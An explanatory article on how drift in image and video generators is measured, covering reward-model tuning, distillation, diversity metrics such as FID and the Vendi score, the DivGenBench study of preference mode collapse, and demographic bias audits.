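# How drift in image and video generators is evaluated, and what automated judges miss

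## What is drift in an image or video generator, and where do automated scores enter?

An image or video generator is a model that makes pictures or clips from a text prompt. Most current generators are diffusion or flow models, which turn random noise into an image over a series of steps, so a new draw of noise (a new "seed") gives a different picture for the same prompt. Developers usually modify a finished generator by tuning it to raise a score, compressing it into a faster version or retraining it on cleaner data. Any of these changes can alter its output in ways nobody requested, such as showing fewer kinds of people, settling on one glossy style or producing videos that barely move. This unrequested change is called drift. Researchers look for it with diversity metrics, bias audits, fixed test suites and, increasingly, other AI models that act as judges. The problem is that many of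 these judges are also used to train generators, or are closely related to models that are.

### Defaults and drift

Mathematically, a generator is a probability distribution. For a prompt c, it gives each possible output x a probability p(x | c), and every image is one draw. Most prompts leave most details open. "A doctor at work" specifies a doctor and some activity, but not the doctor's sex, age or skin colour, the room, the light, or whether the result looks like a photograph or a painting. The generator has to fill in these details, and the ones it produces most often are its defaults. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) notes that "a doctor" may always yield a man in a white coat, and "a wedding cake" a tall, tiered, white one. Pictures without people have defaults too. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) compared images from neutral prompts such as "a car" with images from prompts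 that named a demographic group. Across eight kinds of object, the neutral images most resembled those for middle-aged people, white people and men.

Drift is a change in these defaults, relative to a reference model, that neither the prompt nor the developer specified. The reference is usually the generator before tuning. To measure drift, an evaluator gives both versions the same prompt many times, labels an attribute in every image and compares the share of images with each label. A common measure is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. If the reference draws 60% of doctors as men and the tuned version draws 85%, the total variation is 0.25.

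Such a change can be invisible in any single picture. *DefaultShift* (2026), an audit of generators accelerated to run in fewer steps, found that individual images stayed plausible while repeated samples clustered around particular colours. The audit also ran 32 occupation prompts with 64 seeds each and labelled the people in the images using a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text. Perceived skin tones from one accelerated model, Turbo, differed from its reference by 0.111 on an adjusted total-variation scale. The difference for another, Lightning, was 0.016, with an interval that included zero. The effect of acceleration on defaults therefore varies between models, so each model needs its own measurement.

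Drift differs from bias because it is defined by change. A generator that draws nine doctors in ten as men both before and after an update is biased but has not drifted. An unrequested change that reduces a skew still counts as drift. *DefaultShift* recorded a small example in an accelerated version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, where gender skew fell by 0.026.

Drift also differs from intended change, though one round of tuning often causes both. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows images for the prompt "A zebra to the right of a fire hydrant". Tuning for correct object placement is meant to put the zebra on the right more often, but in the paper's comparison a standard tuning method also made the zebras and streets more alike from seed to seed. (The paper uses "drift" more broadly, for any distance from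 the original model's outputs, wanted or not.) Loss of quality is also distinct from drift. A viewer can see a duplicated limb in one image, whereas a thousand images can show severe drift even if each one is flawless.

### What moves the defaults

Tuning is the most direct cause of drift. The developer chooses a reward model, which scores each output, and trains the generator to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Any trait that tends to accompany a high score also becomes more likely.

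Filtering acts earlier, when developers discard training images that score below some threshold. The generator then learns the distribution of the images that remain. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) audited a widely used aesthetic filter. It found that the strictest threshold in common use disproportionately kept images whose captions mention women and removed those whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people, although nobody had written a rule to do either.

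Distillation, which trains a fast "student" model to do in a few steps what a slow "teacher" does in many, can cause drift even when no preference score is involved. *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that distilled models produce less varied output than their base models, and that letting the base model take only the first step restores the variety. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) also finds that most of the loss occurs in the first step. It tested this by replacing the student's first step with the teacher's path and leaving the other three steps unchanged. Its fix does not need the teacher's path. A light round of tuning after distillation, with very few trainable parameters, raised diversity in several image models and a video model, but lowered quality on some metrics.

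A generator's defaults can change even when its weights stay fixed. Some products place a hidden instruction, the system prompt, before the user's text. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) found that removing the system prompt weakened the gender associations in the text representation that the generator uses to make the image.

### The models that give scores

People cannot look at every output of a generator, or at the billions of images in a training set, so developers use models to score them. A few of these models appear throughout the field.

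CLIP is the oldest, and several of the others are built on it. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into lists of numbers called embeddings. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes its training on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. The similarity between a picture's embedding and a prompt's embedding serves as a score for how well the two match.

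The LAION aesthetic predictor takes a CLIP image embedding and predicts how people would answer the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" It does not use the prompt. Schuhmann (2022) reports in *LAION-Aesthetics* that the team tried larger networks, some with slightly lower prediction error, but kept a simple linear model because its top-ranked images looked best to them. The predictor therefore reflects the taste of a few people, through both the ratings and the choice of model.

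Three families of reward model learn from preference data, which are records of the image people chose when they saw two or more for the same prompt. They differ in who made the choices. PickScore learns from *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023), which logged the choices of web-app users who had written their own prompts. For version 2 of the Human Preference Score (HPS), *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) used 57 contractors without specialist training in art. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used trained annotators, who rated each image for fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness before ranking it. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) later rebuilt HPS on a VLM and added real photographs to the comparisons, but only the tenth of each category that an aesthetic predictor had scored highest, so one automated score shaped the training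 data of another.

VQAScore uses no preference data. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, insert the prompt into the question "Does this figure show '{text}'?" and score the image by the probability that a question-answering model assigns to "Yes". For video, they average the score over sampled frames, so it doesn't depend on frame order and misses much of what makes up motion. A VLM judge is more general still, because the evaluator can ask it in words to score, compare or check outputs. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, list some judges that work by prompting alone and others that were trained further to give scores.

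| Model | Built on | Fitted to | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Two encoders, from scratch | 400 million image-text pairs | Similarity of image and text |
| LAION aesthetic predictor, v2 | CLIP embeddings | Ratings of 176,000 generated images, 15,000 logos and 250,000 photographs | Predicted rating; no prompt |
| PickScore | CLIP | 583,747 choices by web-app users | Score for image and prompt |
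| HPS v2 | CLIP | 645,090 comparisons by contractors | Score for image and prompt |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL, a VLM | 1.17 million comparisons | Score with an uncertainty |
| ImageReward | BLIP, another image-text model | 136,892 ranked pairs | Score for image and prompt |
| VQAScore | A visual question-answering model | Questions and answers about images | Probability of "Yes" |
| VLM judge | A general VLM | Broad image and text data, sometimes scoring examples | Score, choice or verdict |

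### From choices to a score

A choice between two images contains no number, so fitting a reward model takes a rule that connects choices to scores. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. If two images for prompt c have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers image 1 is

P(1 preferred to 2 | c) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

When two images have equal scores, the probability that people choose image 1 is 50%. It rises to 62% if image 1 scores 0.5 higher, 73% if it scores 1 higher and 88% if it scores 2 higher. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, which equals the natural logarithm of the odds that people choose image 1.

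The reward model learns from recorded human choices between two images. It scores both images, the formula turns the two scores into a probability for the choice the person made, and training adjusts the model's weights to lower the negative logarithm of that probability. Over many pairs, the model learns to give higher scores to images with features that people tend to choose. PickScore's training counts a tie as half a choice for each image. HPSv3 predicts a mean and a spread for each score, so that pairs on which annotators disagree have less influence on its training.

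The records show which image a person chose but not why. If people usually choose the glossier of two equally faithful pictures, gloss raises the score, even if no one would have named it as a merit. PickScore also matched users' choices only 70.5% of the time in tests by Kirstain and colleagues, with half credit for some ties. Random guessing scored 56.8%, and human annotators who had not written the prompts scored 68.0%. PickScore therefore predicts a stranger's choice as well as another person does, but much of its remaining error could be systematic.

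### Four uses of the same scores

Developers use these scores at four points. First, they filter training data. Schuhmann's team used the aesthetic predictor to select 600 million captioned images with scores of 5 or more, and the makers of Stable Diffusion trained its first version on that subset. Second, they use the scores to train the generator. Xu and colleagues stop generation at a random late step, predict the finished image, score it with ImageReward and use the gradient of the score to update the generator's weights. Third, they pick the best of several outputs, as Xu and colleagues did with 64 images per prompt. Fourth, they evaluate finished generators, often to report that one is better than another.

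There was good reason to trust the scores in that last role. When Xu and colleagues ranked six generators by average ImageReward score, the order matched that of human annotators. The rank correlation with the human order was 0.60 for CLIP and 0.09 for FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. But nobody had yet tuned those six generators against ImageReward. Once a developer does so, a higher ImageReward score shows that the training raised the score it was meant to raise, and the earlier agreement with people is no longer evidence that they would prefer the new images.

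Switching to a different score for the evaluation helps only to the extent that its errors differ, and three of the scores in the table start from CLIP, so they may share errors. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, find demographic preferences in several of these scores. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, find a preference for attractive faces. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) argues that what looks like a demographic preference is a preference for fidelity.

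### How a slight preference becomes a large shift

Training on reward alone would favour piling all probability onto the highest-scoring outputs. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for leaving the reference model. Writing p for the reference and q for the tuned generator, they maximise

(average reward under q) − β · KL(q ‖ p).

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(q ‖ p), is the average of log(q/p) over outputs drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The number β sets the price of separation. The best possible q has a simple form:

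q(x | c) = p(x | c) · exp(r(x, c) / β) / Z(c),

where Z(c) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. *DreOPD* (2026) has a short proof. Merging the reward and the penalty into one logarithm turns the objective into a constant, β log Z, minus β times the divergence between q and the distribution on the right-hand side. A divergence is never negative and vanishes only when its two arguments are equal, so the maximum lies exactly there. (Some texts, among them *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026), multiply the reward by β where this formula divides by it, so that a large β means a strong push.)

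Suppose the reference generator, given the prompt "a doctor at work", produces images with glossy studio light and images with ordinary office light equally often, and the glossy ones score 0.5 higher. On the Bradley-Terry scale this is a mild preference, with 62 people in 100 choosing gloss. At β = 0.25 the formula multiplies the odds of gloss by exp(0.5 / 0.25) = exp(2), about 7.4, and the glossy share rises from 50% to 88%. At β = 0.1 the factor is exp(5), about 148, and the share passes 99%. The tuned generator's output matches the human split of 62 to 38 only at β = 1. Any smaller β exaggerates that split, because tuning divides the log-odds of the human choice by β.

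The penalty does so little here because moving from an even split to all gloss increases it by at most β times log 2. At β = 0.1 that is 0.07, while the average reward rises by 0.25. Low-scoring kinds of image that start out rare become even rarer. If office light had begun at 10%, then β = 0.25 would leave it at about 1.5%. Within each kind, images with equal scores keep their relative probabilities, so every glossy doctor still looks like one the reference model might have drawn, and only the frequency of glossy doctors has changed.

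Real training usually stops before the endpoint that the formula describes. Developers also rescale rewards and approximate the penalty, so β values are not directly comparable across systems. Still, the values in use are small. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which uses a VLM judge to provide the reward, sets β to 0.01 for text-to-image generation. At that value, a reward difference of 0.05 would be enough for the 99% shift. Dropping the reward model and training directly on the preference pairs does not help, since *Preference-Based Alignment of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) derives that method from the same optimum.

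Selecting images by score can produce a similar shift without any training. If half of a generator's images were glossy and every glossy image outscored every plain one, the best of four would be glossy about 94% of the time, because a plain image would be selected only when all four were plain.

Two generators can reach the same reward after drifting different distances from their original models, depending on the tuning method. Passaro and colleagues added a term that penalises changes in the generated images themselves. Their generators showed up to 12% less drift, in their broad sense of the term, and up to 29% more diversity than generators tuned to the same reward with the usual penalty.

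## How is a loss of variety measured?

When Passaro and colleagues reported up to 29% more diversity, they used a diversity metric, which measures how varied a set of outputs is. Computing one requires choosing which images go into the set, which encoder turns them into embeddings, and which formula turns the embeddings into a number. Each choice can hide a loss of variety that a different choice would reveal.

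### One prompt or many

If a generator has one fixed picture for each prompt, a hundred requests for "a doctor at work" give a hundred copies of the same doctor. An evaluator who takes one image from each of a hundred different prompts would still find plenty of variety, because the prompts differ. Detecting the collapse requires generating many images per prompt and measuring each group separately. If a tuned generator instead gives every prompt the same golden light but keeps varying the composition, the images for any one prompt may still differ a good deal, and the sameness shows up only in a comparison across prompts.

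Tuning can make a generator's pooled images more varied while most batches for a single prompt still lack some categories of people. In *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and pooled its images from 200 occupation prompts. The pooled images' score from an independent classifier rose from 0.49 to 0.77, on a scale where 1 means equal shares of five perceived racial categories. But all five categories appeared in only 19% of the 16-image batches for a single prompt, up from 9% before tuning. If a generator picked a category evenly at random for each image, all five would appear in 86% of batches.

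Drift is a change in a generator's defaults, so prompts that leave the style or other attributes open reveal it most directly. Prompts that specify different styles or attributes instead test whether the generator follows instructions. A generator may produce a convincing Cubist guitar or Rococo garden on request and still return the same glossy photograph whenever the prompt leaves the style open.

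### Distance from a reference set

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares generated images with a reference set, usually of real photographs. Inception, a network that learned to classify photographs, turns each image into 2,048 numbers. The evaluator then computes the mean μ of these embeddings and their covariance Σ, which records how widely they spread and in which directions, for the reference set (r) and the generated set (g). The distance is

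FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better, and a reliable estimate usually takes tens of thousands of generated images. For drift, the reference can be the output of the generator before tuning, as in Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*.

With one number per image instead of 2,048, the FID formula reduces to (μᵣ − μ_g)² + (σᵣ − σ_g)², where μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation. If the reference set has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a generator with the right mean but half the standard deviation scores (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. A generator with the right standard deviation but a mean that is off by 0.5 also scores 0.25, and so does one with the right mean and a standard deviation of 1.5. The same score can therefore mean a loss of variety, a gain in variety, or a shift with no change in variety.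 FID also compares only means and covariances. A reference set split evenly between −1 and +1 has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a generator whose images form a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation gets a perfect score, even though most of its images fall between the two kinds in the reference set.

The Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) applies the same formula to whole clips. Its usual encoder, I3D, learned to recognise human actions in short videos, so motion can affect the embedding. But a single frame is enough to recognise many actions, such as swimming in a pool, so the embedding may hold more about the setting than about the movement. *Bridging Text and Video Generation* (Kumar, Bhandari and Maragatham, 2025), a survey of text-to-video models, warns that automated metrics often fail to capture temporal coherence. A narrower range of scenes, weaker motion and a change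 of lighting can also each raise FVD by the same amount.

### Precision, recall, density and coverage

A second group of metrics separates the quality of images from their variety. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, draw a ball around every embedding, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour in the same set. Naeem and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, added two measures that use only the balls around reference images:

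- Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one reference ball.
- Recall is the share of reference images that fall inside at least one generated ball.
- Density is the average number of reference balls that contain a generated image, divided by k.
- Coverage is the share of reference balls that contain at least one generated image.

Precision and density describe how realistic the generated images are, while recall and coverage describe how much of the reference set they span. The last two can disagree badly. Put four reference images on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and four generated images at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 9, with k = 1. The stray image at 9 is 8.5 away from its nearest generated neighbour, so its ball is huge and takes in the reference images at 1, 2 and 3. Recall is a perfect 1.0, although no generated image lies anywhere near 2 or 3. Coverage is 0.5, because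 only the reference balls around 0 and 1 contain a generated image. (Precision is 0.75 and density 1.5.)

These measures also disagree in practice. In *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tuned an image generator called SiT and measured its precision, recall, density and coverage. Recall fell from 0.753 to 0.726, which suggests a loss of variety, while coverage rose from 0.870 to 0.895, which suggests a gain. Precision and density also rose. If the tuned generator produced fewer stray images, that would explain the pattern, and the lower recall would not mean a loss of variety. The four numbers alone cannot confirm this explanation.

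### Differences within the set

Other metrics need no reference set. The simplest is the average distance between pairs. For n images of the same prompt it is

D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) · Σ d(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j.

The distance d comes from a neural network. LPIPS compares two images at five depths of an image classifier called VGG. DreamSim uses an encoder that researchers adjusted to match human judgements of similarity. Many evaluators simply take one minus the cosine similarity of two CLIP or DINOv2 embeddings. (DINOv2 is an encoder that learned from images without labels.)

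The Vendi score estimates how many distinct images a set contains. It starts from a table K of the similarities between all pairs, with 1 on the diagonal, and takes the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of K/n, which add up to 1. As *It's Never Too Late* (2026) sets out, the score is the exponential of their Shannon entropy:

Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

The score ranges from 1, when all the images are alike, to the number of images, when they have nothing in common. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) uses eight images per prompt, so the maximum score is 8.

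Four images made up of two pairs of duplicates, with no similarity between the pairs, give eigenvalues of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The entropy is log 2 and the score is 2.0, which matches the number of distinct pictures. If instead every pair of images has similarity 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, and the score is about 1.8.

| Four images | Average distance (1 − similarity) | Vendi score |
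|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 1.0 |
| Every pair has similarity 0.8 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| Two identical pairs, unrelated to each other | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| Every pair has similarity 1/3 | 0.67 | 3.5 |
| All unrelated | 1 | 4.0 |

The third and fourth rows have the same average distance, but only the third set consists of duplicates. Only the Vendi score distinguishes the two sets. This difference may not always matter in practice. *Diagnosing Diversity Collapse and Validating Mask-Conditioned Diffusion for Labeled Microtubule Microscopy* (2026) computed the Vendi score and the average similarity for 161 saved versions of a generator of microscope images, using the same embeddings. The correlation between the two measures had an absolute value of 0.98, so reporting both would have counted the same evidence twice.

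Both measures also increase with any kind of variety, including variety among broken images. A set of unrelated smears can score higher than a set of good portraits, so the evaluator has to check quality separately.

Liu and colleagues used several of these metrics to measure how much variety was lost when they tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise its PickScore. They used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that generates a group of images per prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The normalised reward rose from 0.27 to 0.59, while the average DreamSim distance fell from 0.75 to 0.38 and the Vendi score fell from 79.0 to 36.9. A form of recall on which the untuned generator scores 1.00 fell to 0.20. Adding the usual penalty for diverging from the reference model raised the Vendi score only to 43.7.

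The metrics all showed a large loss of variety after tuning, but they sometimes ranked the tuned generators differently. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the version tuned on PickScore had less variety than the version tuned on HPS v2 by a CLIP-based measure (0.097 against 0.142), but more by the Vendi score (36.2 against 33.8).

### What the encoder leaves out

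All these formulas work on embeddings. If an encoder gives two images the same embedding, the distance between them is zero, however different they look to a person. A loss of variety in features that the embeddings don't capture is a blind spot, meaning that the metric systematically misses it and more samples do not help.

Inception is an especially narrow choice, because it was trained only to distinguish a fixed list of object categories. In *Exposing Flaws of Generative Model Evaluation Metrics and Their Unfair Treatment of Diffusion Models*, Stein and colleagues (2023) compared metrics with human judgements and recommended DINOv2 embeddings instead. In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana and colleagues (2024) switched to CLIP embeddings and also replaced the Fréchet formula. Their metric, CMMD, uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the average similarity within the reference set, plus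 the average similarity within the generated set, minus twice the average similarity between the two. CMMD is zero when the two distributions of embeddings match, and with a suitable measure of similarity it detects differences in shape as well as in mean and covariance.

An experiment in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on the encoder. The researchers trained copies of one generator, pMF-B, to reduce the Fréchet distance in different embedding spaces, then scored every copy with every encoder. To make the scores comparable, they divided each distance by the same encoder's distance for real photographs outside the training set. A score of 1.00 therefore means that a copy's images are as close to the training photographs as those other real photographs are. None of the copies was trained on CLIP embeddings, so the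 CLIP column is an independent check.

| Encoder in the training loss | FID | Ratio, DINOv2 | Ratio, CLIP | Average ratio, six encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 10.13 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 7.52 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 2.11 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 5.30 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP 2 | 7.71 | 4.27 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP 2, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 4.65 | 9.81 | 4.20 |
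| (Real photographs) | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Training on Inception embeddings cut FID to 0.81, below the 1.68 of real photographs, while the CLIP ratio hardly changed. Training on SigLIP 2, a relative of CLIP, more than doubled FID and more than halved the CLIP ratio. The SigLIP 2 copy had the worst FID in the table, yet Yang and colleagues found that it and the other copies trained on modern encoders drew objects with better structure than the Inception copy did. When they asked people to choose between generated and real images, people chose the real photographs more often, even against a larger generator whose FID was 0.77.

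Averaging over six encoders reduces the dependence on any one of them, but it cannot reveal a change that all six miss. The microscopy study had a similar problem with its own metrics. Its generator lost variety in texture late in training, and the standard metrics did not detect the loss. The evidence for it was that a separate measure of colour began to move in the opposite direction to the similarity scores.

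### Preference mode collapse

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed attempt to measure how tuning on human preference affects variety, in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared at CVPR 2026. They use "preference mode collapse" to mean a form of reward hacking in which a tuned generator comes to produce a narrow range of high-scoring images, such as one face, one style or one overexposed look.

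To measure it they built DivGenBench, a set of 3,200 prompts, with 800 for each of four dimensions. The identity prompts ask for portraits and name an age, an ethnicity, a gender and a facial feature. The style prompts name one of 27 historical art styles. The layout prompts ask for two to five of some object, and the tonal prompts name a level of saturation, contrast or brightness. Each dimension has its own score:

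- **Identity Divergence Score (IDS).** A face-recognition network, ArcFace, embeds every generated face, and the score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs. Lower means more varied faces.
- **Artistic Style Coverage (ASC).** For every generated image, the evaluator finds the painting in the WikiArt collection with the most similar style embedding, and counts how many different paintings come up. A statistical correction estimates what share of the collection an unlimited number of images would reach. The score is that share divided by the share that real paintings reach.
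- **Spatial Dispersion Index (SDI).** A detector draws boxes around the objects in several images of the same prompt. The evaluator pairs up the boxes of two images so that they overlap as much as possible, and the score is one minus the average overlap.
- **Photographic Variance Score (PVS).** The score adds up the standard deviations, across images, of saturation, brightness and contrast.

Chen and colleagues applied DivGenBench to FLUX.1 Dev, a widely used open generator, before and after tuning on HPS version 2.1 with four methods. DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO are forms of GRPO, while SRPO and the paper's own method, D²-Align, follow the gradient of the reward directly.

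| Generator | HPS v2.1 reward | IDS (lower is more varied) | ASC | SDI | PVS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX, untuned | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO reached the highest reward and lost the most variety on every measure, including three-quarters of its style coverage. But the four scores do not always change in the same direction. When Chen and colleagues added a CLIP score to the reward, the faces from DanceGRPO became slightly more varied than those from untuned FLUX (0.252), while its style coverage fell to 0.108. A single diversity score would have shown only a mild change.

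D²-Align starts from the observation that HPS overrates smooth, glossy pictures. Adding the word "realistic" to the prompt before scoring lowers the reward of a glossy image. The method replaces such hand-picked words with a learned direction b in the space of text embeddings. It has two stages. In the first, the generator stays fixed and 3,000 training steps adjust b. For a prompt with text embedding e, the method forms e₊ = e + b and e₋ = e − b, rescales both to unit length, and scores the image against

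ẽ = e₋ + ω(e₊ − e₋), with ω = 1.5.

Without the rescaling, this would be e + 2b. Training chooses the b that maximizes the scores of the fixed generator's images. In the second stage, b stays fixed, and 20 steps of tuning raise the corrected score. A plausible reading is that b moves each prompt's embedding toward the look the untuned generator already has, so becoming glossier raises the generator's score less.

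Some of the difference between methods could come from how much each one changed the generator, since DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO trained for 300 steps, while SRPO and D²-Align trained for 20. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues kept the rest of DanceGRPO's training the same but replaced its reward with the corrected one. Style coverage rose from 0.130 to 0.205 and PVS from 0.259 to 0.437, both above untuned FLUX, so the correction preserves variety in a long run as well. But the HPS reward also dropped from 0.361 to 0.319, close to untuned FLUX's score, and part of the preserved variety may come from a weaker push toward high HPS scores.

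The human evaluations support the main finding. In the first, 20 people compared images from all five generators for 100 ordinary prompts. They preferred D²-Align's image overall in 48.2% of cases, where an even split would give 20%. In the second, 20 people looked at 80 sets of images from DivGenBench prompts and chose the generator that best reflected the requested diversity and avoided repetition. They noticed the collapse that the automated scores had measured. For tonal variety, they chose D²-Align 33.7% of the time, untuned FLUX 26.7%, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. For style, they chose FLUX 18.2% of the time and Flow-GRPO 8.6%.

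Most of DivGenBench tests how well a generator follows what Chen and colleagues call "diverse, explicit instructions". Only SDI compares images made from the same prompt. A generator that draws all 27 styles on request would do well on ASC even if "a doctor at work" always produced the same man in the same light. The benchmark shows that tuning can stop a generator from drawing what people ask for. Measuring how tuning changes what it draws when they leave the choice open requires prompts without the keywords.

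### Diversity as a training target

If tuning reduces variety, an obvious remedy is to add a diversity metric to the reward. Three of the studies above do this in different ways.

Li and colleagues use FID as a reward for tuning an image generator. FID scores a whole set of images rather than a single image, so they keep a pool of 5,000 generated images, replace 50 of them with new ones of the same categories, and recompute FID. The lower the new FID, the higher the reward for the 50 new images. Tuning the generator SiT this way lowered its FID from 8.30 to 5.77. When they instead tuned SiT on ImageReward, which scores images one at a time, its FID rose to 34.26 and its images became near-copies of one another with rainbow patterns.

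Liu and colleagues add a bonus to each image's reward based on its DreamSim distance from the other images in its group. They cap the bonus because noisy or low-quality images can get exaggerated diversity scores.

Onoda and colleagues start from a list of kinds of image that the generator should cover, such as colours. For a set of k images x₁, …, x_k of one prompt, the reward is

G = Σ_d w_d · maxᵢ r_d(xᵢ),

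where r_d(xᵢ) says how well image i represents kind d and w_d is that kind's weight. Only the best image of each kind counts, so a second red picture adds little and the first blue one adds a lot. If every image belongs to exactly one kind and kind d has probability q_d, the expected reward is Σ w_d[1 − (1 − q_d)^k]. With two equally weighted kinds and k = 2, a generator that splits 90 to 10 earns 0.99 + 0.19 = 1.18, while an even split earns 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5. With k = 1 both earn exactly 1, which is why rewards for single images cannot encourage variety of this kind. In a test with seven colour categories, which a fixed rule computed from the pixels, the average best score per colour rose from 0.236 to 0.370. Tuning with the same colour scores at k = 1 left it at 0.227.

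Once a metric is used as a reward, though, it is no longer an independent check. For the same reason, a higher ImageReward score is weak evidence that a generator tuned on ImageReward has improved. Any encoder registers some differences and misses others, and training reinforces whatever lowers the metric, including changes that the encoder misreads as improvements.

In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) froze a generator and searched for a single noise pattern that would lower FID when added to every image. The pattern was plainly visible and made the pictures worse, but it improved FID from 3.31 to 2.56. They then trained a different generator to reduce the Fréchet distance in Inception's embedding space. Between 50,000 and 75,000 training steps, that distance fell by 29.4% while the same distance in CLIP's space rose by 8.5%.

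Adding more encoders to the reward does not fully solve the problem. Gao and colleagues took a generator trained on three encoders at once and tested it with three others. When they added a critic network that scores realism patch by patch, FID improved from 1.00 to 0.90, but the average ratio on the held-out encoders worsened from 8.45 to 8.90. Their own method keeps the three training encoders fixed and adds a fourth, which it continually retrains to find the remaining differences between real and generated images. This reduced the held-out ratio to 6.03.

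A gain on the trained metric can still be real, and metrics not used in training help show whether it is. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the Fréchet distance with DINOv2 embeddings fell by 28%, almost as much as FID, so the improvement was not specific to Inception. Liu and colleagues' evidence is more mixed. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore, their method scored 0.570 on the DreamSim distance it had trained on, against 0.419 for Nabla-GFlowNet. The two were nearly level on the Vendi score, at 44.9 and 44.2, so most of the DreamSim lead did not carry over. Their method still reached a much higher PickScore reward, 0.92 against 0.56, without giving up more variety.

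In their experiment on perceived race, Onoda and colleagues varied the set size k and scored the results with the CLIP-based reward and two evaluators they had kept out of training. All three scores rose steeply up to k = 5, the number of categories. Beyond that, the scores from the two held-out evaluators levelled off, while the CLIP score kept rising. The method cannot create a kind of image that the generator never produces, and it gives no reward for a kind that is missing from its list.

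## How does a bias audit show which people and things a generator has begun to favour?

A diversity metric can show that a generator's images have become more alike, but not which people or things have become rarer. When the pictures for "a doctor at work" lose variety, the generator may be drawing fewer women, older people or places other than hospital wards. To find out which, researchers use a disaggregated audit, in which they label every image and report the results separately for each group or attribute. An audit can also catch changes that don't reduce variety. If a generator goes from drawing 70% of doctors as men to drawing 70% as women, it now favours women, although the mix is as varied as before.

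### From neutral prompts to shares

The auditor generates many images from neutral prompts, which name a subject but don't specify the attribute being audited. A classifier, a VLM or a group of people then labels that attribute in each image. To find bias, the auditor compares the share of images with each label to a baseline, such as an equal split. To find drift, the auditor compares these shares with the reference model's, using the same prompts, settings and labeller for both models.

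Early audits looked for bias in a single version of a generator. For *DALL-Eval*, Cho, Zala and Bansal (2022) combined 83 professions with "a man", "a woman" and "a person", and added the three subjects on their own, which made 252 prompts with nine images each. They labelled gender by asking BLIP-2, a VLM, whether the person looked male or female. In their tests it was right 82% of the time, compared with 66% for CLIP. The images showed stereotypes such as female receptionists and male plumbers. Stable Diffusion leaned toward one gender or skin tone more than minDALL-E, another generator, did, according to the summary in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023). *Stable Bias*, a large audit of Stable Diffusion by Luccioni and colleagues (2023), found persistent bias even when the prompts contained no explicit demographic cues, as *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) reports.

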